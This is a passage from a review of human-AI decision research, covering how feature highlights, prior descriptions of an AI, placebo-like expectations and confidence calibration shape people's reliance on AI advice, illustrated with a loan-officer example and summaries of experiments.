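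Without the explanation, the contributions add up to −0.4. This gives a 40% probability of default, so she grants the loan. The highlighted facts alone would give 77%, and his years in business alone would give 17%. If the highlights draw 70% of her attention (*δ* = 0.7), her estimate is 0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.17, or about 0.59, and she refuses. She refuses whenever *δ* is above roughly 0.55. She has learned nothing new about the shopkeeper, and her view of how much each fact matters has not changed.

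Li and colleagues tested their model with 202 online participants, who judged from six facts whether patients had diabetes. For 46 of them, the screen highlighted the two facts that had most influenced an AI's prediction but did not show the prediction. In this group, the attention model predicted 71.5% of decisions correctly, compared with 72.8% for an ordinary logistic regression. It did slightly better on another measure of fit, so there is no strong reason to prefer either model. The same framework clearly outperformed other models when people saw the AI's recommendation, but those cases had no highlights and the framework uses different equations for them.

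The equation also builds in part of what it should explain. Because *δ* and 1 − *δ* add up to 1, any extra attention to the highlighted facts must reduce attention to the others. The equation therefore cannot represent an explanation that makes people pay more attention to all the facts.

### Evidence that attention moves

People's accounts suggest that explanations redirect attention. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) tested SHAP, a common method that assigns each input a share of the model's prediction. Participants' written reasoning indicated that large SHAP values could draw attention to facts that people otherwise ignored. However, the explanations made no detectable difference to how well people processed alerts, and further tests suggested that any benefit was small. After the facts themselves, participants relied most on the model's confidence score.

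Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with an AI's prediction. Eight predictions came with a feature-based explanation, and the other eight came with two similar past cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the right answer. The AI was wrong in six of the 16 cases.

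For biographies, the feature-based explanation coloured the words that had influenced the prediction. One participant said that the interface led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. Another complained that the highlights made them "think less", even when the coloured words were uninformative.

Chen and colleagues found that participants drew on intuitions about the right answer, about which features matter, and about what AI systems are bad at. Each could lead them to override a prediction, because they already had a firm view of their own, found a reason that looked wrong, or saw a sign that the prediction was unreliable. Highlights seemed to interfere with forming a view. On the income task, participants with feature-based explanations abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in eight cases, and in five of those they said their own intuition was weak.

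Similar cases interfered less than highlights did. When the AI misjudged a biography that participants had earlier judged correctly, they kept the right answer 75% of the time with similar cases and 41% with highlights. These figures come from only 20 and 17 decisions. The similar cases also included extra information, the right answers, so attention may not explain the difference. Since nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, the study cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the AI's answer.

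A rival theory holds that people treat a highlight mainly as evidence about the AI. According to Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, people assume that an AI will decide as they would, and interpret its saliency map by comparing it with the explanation they would give themselves. Let *c* be a possible answer, such as "toaster", and *e* the map. Then

*P*(*c* given *e*) ∝ *P*(*c*) × exp(−*λ* × (1 − similarity))

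*P*(*c*) is how likely the person thought that answer was before seeing the map. The similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the map matches the one she would draw to justify the answer, and *λ* sets how quickly support for the answer falls as the two maps diverge. Suppose she gives "quill" a 30% chance, and the map has a similarity of 0.8 to her map for "quill" and 0.3 to her map for "toaster". With *λ* at 3, the map supports "quill" about 4.5 times as strongly as "toaster", and her estimate for "quill" rises to 66%.

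Yang and colleagues asked one group to mark the important regions of 89 images and others to guess how an AI had classified them. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with the guesses (0.86), but guessing an AI's answer is only a proxy task. A highlight in a place that makes no sense would distinguish the two theories. If highlights simply redirect attention, that part of the image should have more influence on the decision. If people compare the AI's explanation with their own, they should conclude that the AI probably gave an answer they would not have expected.

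### When a reason contradicts what people believe

An explanation may highlight a fact about which the person already has an opinion. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied this in a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there must assess whether newly registered people are likely to be out of work for a year or more. In the experiment, all of them saw a model's risk score and its rating of low, medium or high, which they could keep or change. In three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw six facts that had contributed to the rating, while 77 counsellors in three other centres did not.

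To find where the counsellors disagreed with the model, the researchers ran two regressions on data from the centres without explanations, using LASSO, a method that drops weak predictors. The first related the model's predictions to facts about each person. The second related the counsellors' rating changes to the same kinds of facts. The researchers assumed that if a fact regularly led counsellors to lower a rating, they considered it a good sign. A college education stood out because the model associated it with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, whereas the counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

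Wan and colleagues compared the final ratings with later outcomes in 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. When the six facts did not include college education, counsellors with explanations were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without. When they did include it, the gap was 10.4 points wider (standard error 3.0). The control group was a fair comparison because the researchers knew which of its cases would have had college education on the list. Most of the additional loss in accuracy came from cases in which counsellors changed the rating.

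Wan and colleagues argue that the list drew attention to the disputed fact and away from others that mattered, but they did not measure attention. A simpler possibility is that counsellors overrode the AI because one of its reasons looked wrong to them, as people did in Chen and colleagues' study. A counsellor who reads that a degree makes someone a *worse* prospect may do this even after reading everything else on the screen. Either process would produce more mistaken changes, but only a shift in attention would reduce the influence of the remaining facts on the rating.

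The result also depends on whether the counsellors or the model were right about graduates. The pilot ran from October 2019 to June 2020, so many of the graduates were looking for work during the pandemic. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the same conflict could improve decisions where people know something the model doesn't. The experiment also randomised only six job centres, not individual counsellors, so local differences in graduates' prospects could have contributed to the result.

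### When people look at the explanation at all

A list of reasons cannot redirect attention if people don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, which analysed 283 people who did the student drop-out task in a two-step workflow. To catch careless participants, they had hidden an instruction inside one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

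These people were paying some attention to the task. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, and those who decided quickly did no worse. But in the case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, and across all cases people spent 54% as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues infer that people read an explanation closely when the advice surprises them.

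The timing data only partly support this inference. Even with no explanation to read, people took about half as long after agreement, presumably because they had nothing to reconsider, so the relevant measure is how much time the explanation added. In the statistical model, a text explanation roughly quadrupled decision time, whether or not the AI agreed. If someone without an explanation took 5 seconds after a disagreement and 2.7 after an agreement, the text would have added about 15 seconds after the disagreement and 8 after the agreement. This is consistent with people reading less after agreement, but the estimates come from an exploratory analysis, and nobody recorded where people looked.

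If people attend more to what surprises them, they scrutinise explanations least when they and the AI agree on a wrong answer, and highlights may change decisions mostly when the two disagree. When the AI contradicted them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched more often with text or bar charts than without an explanation, but colouring the relevant facts in the student's record had no clear effect, although all three formats conveyed the same kind of information. This doesn't fit well with the theory that marking a fact is enough to give it weight. However, the text and bar-chart groups took part in a second round with a different AI, so the format may not be the cause.

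### First impressions of the AI

The order in which people see an AI's successes and failures can also affect what they do later. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked people to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of policies, using a tool that searched cooking videos for particular activities. The tool recognised the activities in some policies well and those in others poorly. Everyone received the same policies, but one group saw the tool's strengths early and another saw its weaknesses early. Half the participants also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each answer and the activities the tool had detected in them.

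People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and so made significantly more errors, but they had a more accurate idea of what it did well. People who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated the tool.

Nourani and colleagues call this anchoring, where the anchor is an early impression instead of a number. The extra errors alone would not establish anchoring, because someone who has seen a tool succeed repeatedly has good reason to trust it and will make mistakes when the difficult cases arrive. A lasting difference in beliefs among people who have seen the same evidence is a better sign. But the participants chose their own searches, so those who gave up on the tool early may have seen less of what it could do.

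These impressions are of the AI as a whole, so they could change how willing the loan officer is to follow a prediction without changing how much she cares about debt. Nourani and colleagues expected explanations to weaken the influence of the first impression, which is a different role from drawing attention to particular facts.

### What remains when the explanation is gone

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) distinguishes how people use information while they see an explanation from what they believe about the world afterwards. The researchers ran an investment game with 607 laypeople and asked 153 property experts to estimate the listing prices of German apartments. Participants worked alone, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and feature-based explanations. The researchers compared, across these conditions, participants' decisions and their beliefs about which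 features predicted the outcome.

The explanations changed how people weighed the available information and led them to revise their beliefs. People more readily accepted what fitted their existing views, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. The revised beliefs also affected decisions in related areas outside the original task. Bauer and colleagues' result helps explain what happened in the job centres, where reasons that contradicted the counsellors stood out but apparently did not convince them.

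If people learn from explanations, they may also learn from wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, a term from experiments in which misleading information distorted people's memory of an event. In their architecture experiment, people sorted buildings into three styles, first alone, then in one of four experimental groups, then alone again. The AI's advice was always right, but some of its explanations were wrong. These mentioned features that were visible in the picture but attributed them to the wrong style, so they could draw people's attention to a real feature while teaching them to associate it with the wrong style.

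| Group | Accuracy during the main task | Later accuracy without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The difference between correct and wrong explanations was statistically significant during the main task. The paper's abstract also reports impaired ability afterwards, but the test of that hypothesis did not support it. With only 40 people per group and six pictures each, the nine-point difference in later accuracy could have arisen by chance (p = .085). Even a significant difference would not show that wrong explanations do harm, because correct explanations may have helped. People given wrong explanations scored only two points lower than those who saw only the advice. They still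 scored about 11 points higher than on their own first test, evidently because they had learned from seeing the right style for twelve buildings.

The better evidence that wrong explanations misinformed people comes from their descriptions of the three styles at the end. Those who had read wrong explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen only the advice (p = .046 after correction for multiple comparisons). A language model marked the descriptions, and its marks agreed well with those of two human raters. People may therefore have absorbed false ideas about the styles without becoming measurably worse at recognising them, but a single result so close to the significance threshold needs replication.

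### Designs that isolate content priming

An experimenter testing whether highlights change which facts people use has to remove the influence of the AI's answer. The explanation-only condition does this by hiding the prediction. Li and colleagues' highlights suited this condition because they showed which facts mattered but not in which direction, so they revealed less of the prediction than red and green bars would have.

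Varying the order can separate priming from anchoring and learning. The bank could give one group ten applications with debt highlighted, followed by ten with income highlighted. A second group would see the same applications and highlights in reverse order, and a third would see no highlights. Everyone would then judge ten applications without highlights. If the highlights prime people, the most recent ones should have more influence, and the effect should fade over the next few applications. If they anchor people, the first ones should have more influence. If people have learned that both facts matter, the first two groups should differ from the third but not from each other.

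To measure that influence, the bank can run a regression of each officer's decisions on the facts in the files. A computer should choose the highlights at random, because a real explanation highlights debt mainly when debt is high or decisive, which would make the highlight's effect hard to separate from that of the debt itself. The regression then estimates each fact's weight when that fact is highlighted, when another is, and when none is. Suppose highlighting debt raises its weight from 1 to 1.6 and weakens that of years in business from −2 to −1.4. The shopkeeper's total then rises from −0.4 to +0.56, and the officer refuses the loan. If the weight of debt alone had changed, the highlight would have added attention to debt without taking any from other facts, contrary to Li and colleagues' equation.

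A change in the weight an officer gives to debt could mean that she noticed it more or that she came to think it mattered more. Asking about her beliefs before and after, as Bauer and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two. Estimating weights by regression also requires many decisions. Li and colleagues had 30 per person for six facts, while Wan and colleagues pooled the decisions of all their counsellors, which meant assuming that the counsellors shared the same beliefs. Regression can hardly separate the weights of facts that usually occur together, as when the same applicants have both debt and missed payments. In a laboratory, the experimenter can construct applications in which the two vary independently.

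## Expectations about the AI set before the task begins

A loan officer usually hears something about a new model before she uses it. Her manager may praise it, or a colleague may warn her that it rejected several of his best customers. Expectation priming occurs when such a remark gives her a belief about the model that affects how she interprets its answers and explanations. To test for it, an experimenter describes the same AI differently to different groups and compares how they respond.

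In content priming, an explanation draws attention to particular facts about the applicant. Framing instead presents the same information in different words, for example by describing a model as right 80% of the time or wrong 20% of the time.

Plain information about accuracy is harder to separate from expectation priming, because it also creates an expectation. But the officer ought to act on this one. Suppose she judges a share *q* of applications correctly on her own, the model judges a share *p* correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether an applicant will default, one of them must be right. The probability that it is the model is

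*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose an officer who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a model on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If she believes the model is right 90% of the time, she should put the chance that it is right in this case at 79% and follow it. If she believes it is right only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 39%, and she should keep her own answer. Two officers with different beliefs about the model's accuracy may therefore respond in opposite ways to the same prediction and both be reasoning well. An officer who follows the model because someone called it caring has a weaker reason, since that description is little evidence of its accuracy.

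### One chatbot, three descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a chatbot that gave mental health advice. MIT News reports that one group first read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their wellbeing, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to GPT-3, a language model, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7.

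| Average rating | Described as having no motives | Described as manipulative | Described as caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| GPT-3: effective at giving advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |

The descriptions had a statistically significant effect on all three ratings of GPT-3, but not on ELIZA's trustworthiness rating. The manipulative description mainly reduced trust. It may have been hard to believe. Liu told The Tech (2023) that many people who read it did not name manipulation as the AI's motive when asked at the end.

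The differences look much larger when participants are grouped by the motive they themselves attributed to the chatbot. People who thought GPT-3 was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.17, and those who thought it was manipulative rated it at 2.38. But the experimenters did not assign these beliefs, and people may have concluded that the chatbot cared because the conversation went well. The ELIZA data suggest that this happens, since the descriptions had no detectable effect on trust in ELIZA, yet people who thought it was caring rated its trustworthiness at 3.13, compared with 1.35 for those who thought it was manipulative.

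In a conversation, users' expectations can also change how the AI behaves. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who believed the AI was caring became more positive towards it, and its replies then became more positive too. Although the groups used the same chatbot, they therefore read different answers, and some of the difference in their ratings may reflect a real difference in the conversations. This complication doesn't arise with a loan model, because its prediction doesn't depend on the officer's tone.

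### Companions, machines and tools

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about language models, or none. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and one presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. But people who watched the companion video did not trust the models' answers more. Their trust averaged 4.31, compared with 4.77 after the tool video.

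Nine months later, the researchers tested whether the videos also affected behaviour. They had 604 new participants answer eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta, whose answers always came with an explanation. Half of its answers were wrong. Half of its explanations contradicted themselves, equally often for right and wrong answers. For example, Theta answered that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving in the area is banned.

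The videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta, which ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups. But the machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 87% of the answers with consistent explanations and 57% of those with contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a prior message changes how people use explanations. However, the machine video also taught viewers something about how the models work, and that knowledge may explain the result better than a general expectation does. Contradictory explanations also accompanied right answers as often as wrong ones, so rejecting them more often would not by itself have made anyone more accurate.

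Using the AI seems to weaken some of these beliefs. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated language models lower on cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.41) than those who had not (5.83).

### A text that barely changed trust

Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment for *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*. They had 280 people read a short history of AI, a technical account of its abilities or, as a control, a recipe for tiramisu. The participants then imagined using various AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. The text they had read did not significantly affect how much they trusted the systems. Their willingness to follow the systems' advice also did not differ significantly between the technical text (an average of 4.51 out of 7) and the recipe (4.30).

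This doesn't contradict the chatbot experiment. Reading that a chatbot intends to deceive you is an obvious reason to distrust it, but the history of AI gives you no particular reason to trust or distrust an insurance app, so the texts about it may not have changed what people expected. Participants also never used the systems, so they had no answers to interpret.

People's existing attitudes mattered more. In Guidi and colleagues' data, a more positive attitude towards AI was associated with higher trust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly reports that, before receiving any feedback, participants estimated the AI's accuracy to be about 7 percentage points higher, on average, for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Researchers who measure expectations only after describing the AI cannot tell how much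 of each person's expectations came from the description.

### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

A placebo is a sham treatment that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Several experiments have looked for a similar effect with AI by telling people that a system will help them when no such system exists.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments. In the second, 75 people worked on two sets of 40 word puzzles. For one set, they believed that an AI was reading their stress levels through the webcam and adjusting the difficulty. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved almost the same share in both cases (61.2% with and 60.8% without). Afterwards, they still rated their performance with the supposed AI more highly.

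Kosch and colleagues report that people who expected a larger benefit from the AI also did relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). Practice, rather than the expectation itself, could explain this by raising both their forecasts and their scores. Participants made each forecast just before the set it covered, so those who used the "AI" second had already practised.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to create the opposite expectation. They had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen, with and without an AI that supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress levels. Half the participants read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance. The others read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress. Both groups expected to do better with it. Participants' estimates of their own score,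 averaged from before and after the task, were 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without.

Participants also did very slightly better when they thought the AI was on, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and answering 90.1% correctly instead of 89.4%. These differences are too small to matter in most practical settings. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model of decision-making in which people gather evidence until they have enough to respond, and concluded that participants gathered evidence faster when they believed the AI was active.

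The negative description had some effect. In an online follow-up, 90 people read it, and about half of them had to pass a comprehension test before continuing. Those who passed no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, although they still expected to be faster. Some people may therefore keep their high expectations because they don't take in the warning.

Expectations had even less effect in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026). Twenty-eight students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse that the researchers sometimes described as AI-assisted. The students expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but their speed and accuracy did not measurably improve, and they found the mouse no easier to use. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

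None of these tasks required people to accept or reject advice. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller that did. In it, calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of the model but not how far they followed its advice.

### How sure the AI seems

People also judge how confident an adviser is, even when the adviser doesn't say. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on these judgements. In the first, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. The researchers used the same rules to generate both agents' choices and response times, so neither performed better. On a scale from 0 to 100, observers rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

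The gap was smaller for a general knowledge quiz (63 against 59), and there was no overall difference for recognising emotions in faces. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to an AI when they believe it is good at the task. They tested this in their last experiment by manipulating that belief. Fifty-seven people watched two algorithms and learned after each choice whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, and observers no longer received feedback. They rated the previously better algorithm's confidence at 59 and the other's at 55.

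The two algorithms later behaved the same way, so the earlier impression must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that expectations affect how people interpret an AI, although the effect is small for such a large gap in accuracy. Relying on the earlier impression wasn't clearly an error, because without feedback, observers had little reason to abandon what they had learned about each algorithm.

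In another experiment, 52 people judged the images themselves and could then change their answers after seeing advice. They changed their answers more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than another participant. This may have been because they thought the algorithm was more confident, but they also considered it more competent and trustworthy, and the experiment did not separate these beliefs.

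### Priming, replication and demand effects

Priming has a poor reputation in psychology because some of its best-known results have failed to replicate. In a 1996 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". The students then walked more slowly down a corridor. Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Behavioral Priming* (2012), using infrared sensors to time 120 people, and found no effect. In a further experiment, participants walked more slowly only if the experimenters testing them had been led to expect it.

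For Bargh's effect to occur, the words had to bring a stereotype to mind without the students noticing, and the stereotype then had to influence an unrelated action. Explicit statements work much more directly. Someone who reads that a chatbot will try to deceive her knows what she has read, and the warning is relevant when a researcher asks whether she trusts the chatbot. Doyen and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against the effects of explicit descriptions. It should raise more doubt about claims that, say, a robot icon in the corner of the screen changes a loan officer's decisions without the officer noticing.

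However, an explicit statement about the AI makes it easy for participants to guess what the researchers want to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. This could explain some of the ratings of GPT-3, but probably not all of them. Participants who were told that ELIZA was caring didn't rate it as more trustworthy, as they should have if they were only repeating what they had been told.

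Kloft and colleagues argue that demand effects cannot explain their results, because even people who had read that the AI was harmful did better with it. This rules out the possibility that participants were simply complying with the description. But participants knew they were testing an AI and could see on the screen whether it was on, which may have led them to think the researchers hoped it would help.

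The experimenter's own expectations can also affect results in the laboratory, as they did in Doyen and colleagues' study. This was a risk in von Felten and colleagues' experiment, where the supervisor read the descriptions of the mouse aloud. Online experiments avoid this problem, though not demand effects in general.

### Whether explanations override expectations

An explanation could correct a false expectation by giving the loan officer better evidence about the model. It could also reinforce the expectation if she interprets doubtful reasons charitably because she has heard the model is good.

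Most of the evidence concerns what people expect the AI to answer in a particular case, not how good they expect it to be. Interviews for *EUCA* (2021) support Spillner and colleagues' inference that people read explanations less closely when the prediction doesn't surprise them. People would then rarely look for flaws, so a favourable impression would tend to last. However, Yang and colleagues found that people expected an image classifier to be mostly right and that explanations helped them more when it was wrong. The type of explanation may also matter. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), saliency maps encouraged people to consider that the classifier might be wrong, whereas examples reinforced their existing beliefs when it was right.

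A direct test would vary the expectation and the explanation independently. The bank could tell half its officers, chosen at random, that the model had done well in a trial at another bank, and tell the rest that it had done badly. Before the first case, it would ask the officers to estimate the model's accuracy, to check that the descriptions had changed their expectations. All the officers would see the same predictions, some right and some wrong, with no explanation, a sound one, or a flawed one that contradicts the applicant's file.

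Suppose that, without explanations, officers follow 80% of a model's predictions if they have heard good things about it and 50% if they have heard bad things. The table shows three ways they might respond to flawed explanations.

| Possible result | Heard good things | Heard bad things |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups give the flaw the same weight | 57% | 25% |
| The flaw overrides the expectation | 30% | 25% |
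| Officers with high expectations excuse the flaw | 75% | 25% |

The figures in the first row come from dividing each group's odds of following the model by three. Odds are the probability of following it divided by the probability of not following it, so 80% is 4 to 1. The bank should compare odds because differences in percentages can mislead. If a sound explanation tripled the odds in both groups, agreement would rise from 80% to 92% in one and from 50% to 75% in the other. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 17. The explanation would seem to have partly overridden the expectation, even though both groups had given the explanation the same weight.

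The bank would also need a large sample. In a design with two expectations, two types of explanation and equal groups, the estimate of the interaction (how much one factor changes the effect of the other) has twice the standard error of the estimate of either factor's average effect. Detecting an interaction half the size of an average effect therefore takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect. Showing each officer several types of explanation would reduce that number, but the expectation has to differ between officers, because they cannot erase an impression of the model they have already formed.

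## Self-monitoring: how explanations can correct people's view of their own ability

A loan officer who overrates her own judgement will overrule a model too often, even if she has a fair idea of how accurate it is. An explanation could correct her view of her own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which reports two experiments on the question, gives the example of a loan officer who learns that a model puts a lot of weight on whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought hardly mattered. She might decide that the model is mistaken, but she might also suspect that she is worse at assessing new clients than she had assumed, and leave more of those decisions to the model. She would then know more about her limits, though she would be no better at assessing new clients.

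### How people judge their own chances

Nelson and Narens (1990) divide thinking into two levels. At the object level, the officer works on the application, for example by comparing the applicant's debts with his income. At the meta-level, she keeps track of how that work is going (monitoring) and decides what to do next (control). Nelson and Narens developed this framework for memory. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) applied it to reasoning and problem solving, which researchers had studied much less.

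The officer cannot look up whether her view of an applicant is right, so she has to rely on cues. An answer feels right if it comes to mind quickly or fits everything in the file, and it feels doubtful if two facts conflict or something surprises her. These cues are useful but can mislead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, people who reason in a hurry overlook relevant aspects of a problem, and their answers then seem correct because they came easily. For example, an officer may find a florist's application easy to judge because she has never heard that florists earn most of their money in a few weeks of the year.

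She uses the cues to form a confidence judgement, an estimate of how likely she is to be right, which guides what she does next. If she is confident, she stops and decides. If she is less sure, she may keep working or search the accounts for more information. If she sees little chance of success, she may give up or delegate the case. Ackerman sums this up as "monitoring drives control" in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*.

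*Knowing (Not) to Know* argues that an explanation can give people new cues about their own ability, because they compare the AI's logic with their own as they read. A match makes the explanation easy to follow and should raise their confidence, while a mismatch surprises them and should lower it. Whether this makes their view of their ability more accurate depends on the person and the AI. For example, a model that has picked up a chance pattern in old loans could shake a loan officer's confidence in a rule that works.

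The paper also assumes that people delegate mainly because they doubt their own ability, rather than because they think the AI is better. A careful officer would compare their own ability with the model's, and keep a difficult application if the model was even less likely to get it right. An experiment therefore has to measure what people believe about the AI's ability as well as their own.

### Calibration and resolution

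Confidence can be accurate in two senses. Calibration concerns the average:

calibration gap = mean confidence − percentage of correct answers

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Resolution concerns individual cases, and the simplest measure of it is

resolution = mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong

Suppose two officers each assess ten applications and get six right. The first reports 80% confidence whenever she is right and 30% whenever she is wrong. The second always reports 60%.

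| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mean confidence | (6 × 80 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 60% | 60% |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 80 − 30 = 50 points | 60 − 60 = 0 points |

Both officers are perfectly calibrated, but only the first knows which applications to delegate. If a model gets 70% of applications right, whichever ones it is given, the first officer can delegate the four she doubts and expect 6 + 4 × 0.7 = 8.8 correct decisions. The second officer has no reason to pick one application over another, so she can expect 6.4 correct decisions if she delegates four at random and 7 if she delegates all ten.

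The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers depends on how people use the scale. Someone who never goes below 50% or above 70% will get a low score even if she is always more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. A rank correlation avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the answers people are more confident about are more often right. The area under the type-2 ROC curve also avoids it. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for the first officer and 0.5, the chance level, for the second.

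These measures also tend to be higher for people who are better at the task itself, a problem that meta-d′ addresses. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will default. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce a person's pattern of confidence ratings if she used everything she knew when giving them. Comparing meta-d′ with her actual d′ shows how much of that knowledge she uses when rating her confidence.

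Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. The second officer's error is zero. The first officer's is 0.6 × |100 − 80| + 0.4 × |0 − 30| = 24 points, because she is too cautious when right and not cautious enough when wrong. The officer whose confidence is useless for delegating has the lower error, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean better resolution.

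### Physicians who monitor themselves, the AI or both

In a study by Jussupow and colleagues, physicians thought aloud as they used a scan and a table of lung measurements to decide whether a patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers told them the AI was right 90% of the time, but each physician received one right and one wrong recommendation. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

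In the main experiment, 47 novices were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had started with the correct diagnosis, and at least 12 of them abandoned it.

Jussupow and colleagues classified remarks such as "Even though I'm not an expert..." as self-monitoring, and remarks about the AI's abilities or reasoning as system monitoring. They found five patterns of decision-making.

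| Pattern | What the physician did | What the physician monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Kept a first view that matched the AI's, or took that view from the AI to begin with | Little |
| Belief conformity | Sided with whichever she trusted more, herself or the AI, without going back to the data | General beliefs about both |
| Self-justification | Retraced her own reasoning but not the AI's | Mainly herself |
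| System justification | Looked for data that supported the AI, or for a fault that would explain its answer away | Mainly the AI |
| Active consideration | Went through the data again with both answers in mind | Both |

One novice correctly recognised the disease, then noticed that the AI disagreed. She asked herself how accurate she and the tool were, remarked that she was no expert, and switched to the wrong answer without looking at the scan again. Another reinterpreted clear signs of the disease as a milder condition, which let him agree with the AI. Only active consideration usually led to the right diagnosis both when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

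The physicians' confidence did not reliably reflect how well they had checked the AI's answer. Those who explained the answer away, looking only for faults in the AI, rated their confidence at 3.34 on average, about the same as those who considered both sides (3.30). Experience affected the kind of errors more than the number. The experienced radiologists ignored correct advice more often than the novices did and were not significantly more accurate.

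Because the physicians chose their own way of deciding, those who considered both sides may already have been better at diagnosis. The AI also gave no reasons for its recommendations, so the study shows how monitoring can go wrong, but not whether an explanation would improve it.

### Estate agents who overrated themselves

The first experiment in *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this with 149 German estate agents. Each predicted the listing prices of four apartments from eight characteristics, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price, and the ten agents with the most correct predictions won €50 each.

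All the agents first saw three example apartments with the AI's predictions. A randomly chosen group also saw feature-based explanations for the three examples and a global explanation, a set of charts showing how each characteristic affected the AI's predictions on average. The researchers did not tell anyone how accurate the AI was. The agents then estimated what percentage of their own predictions and of the AI's would be correct.

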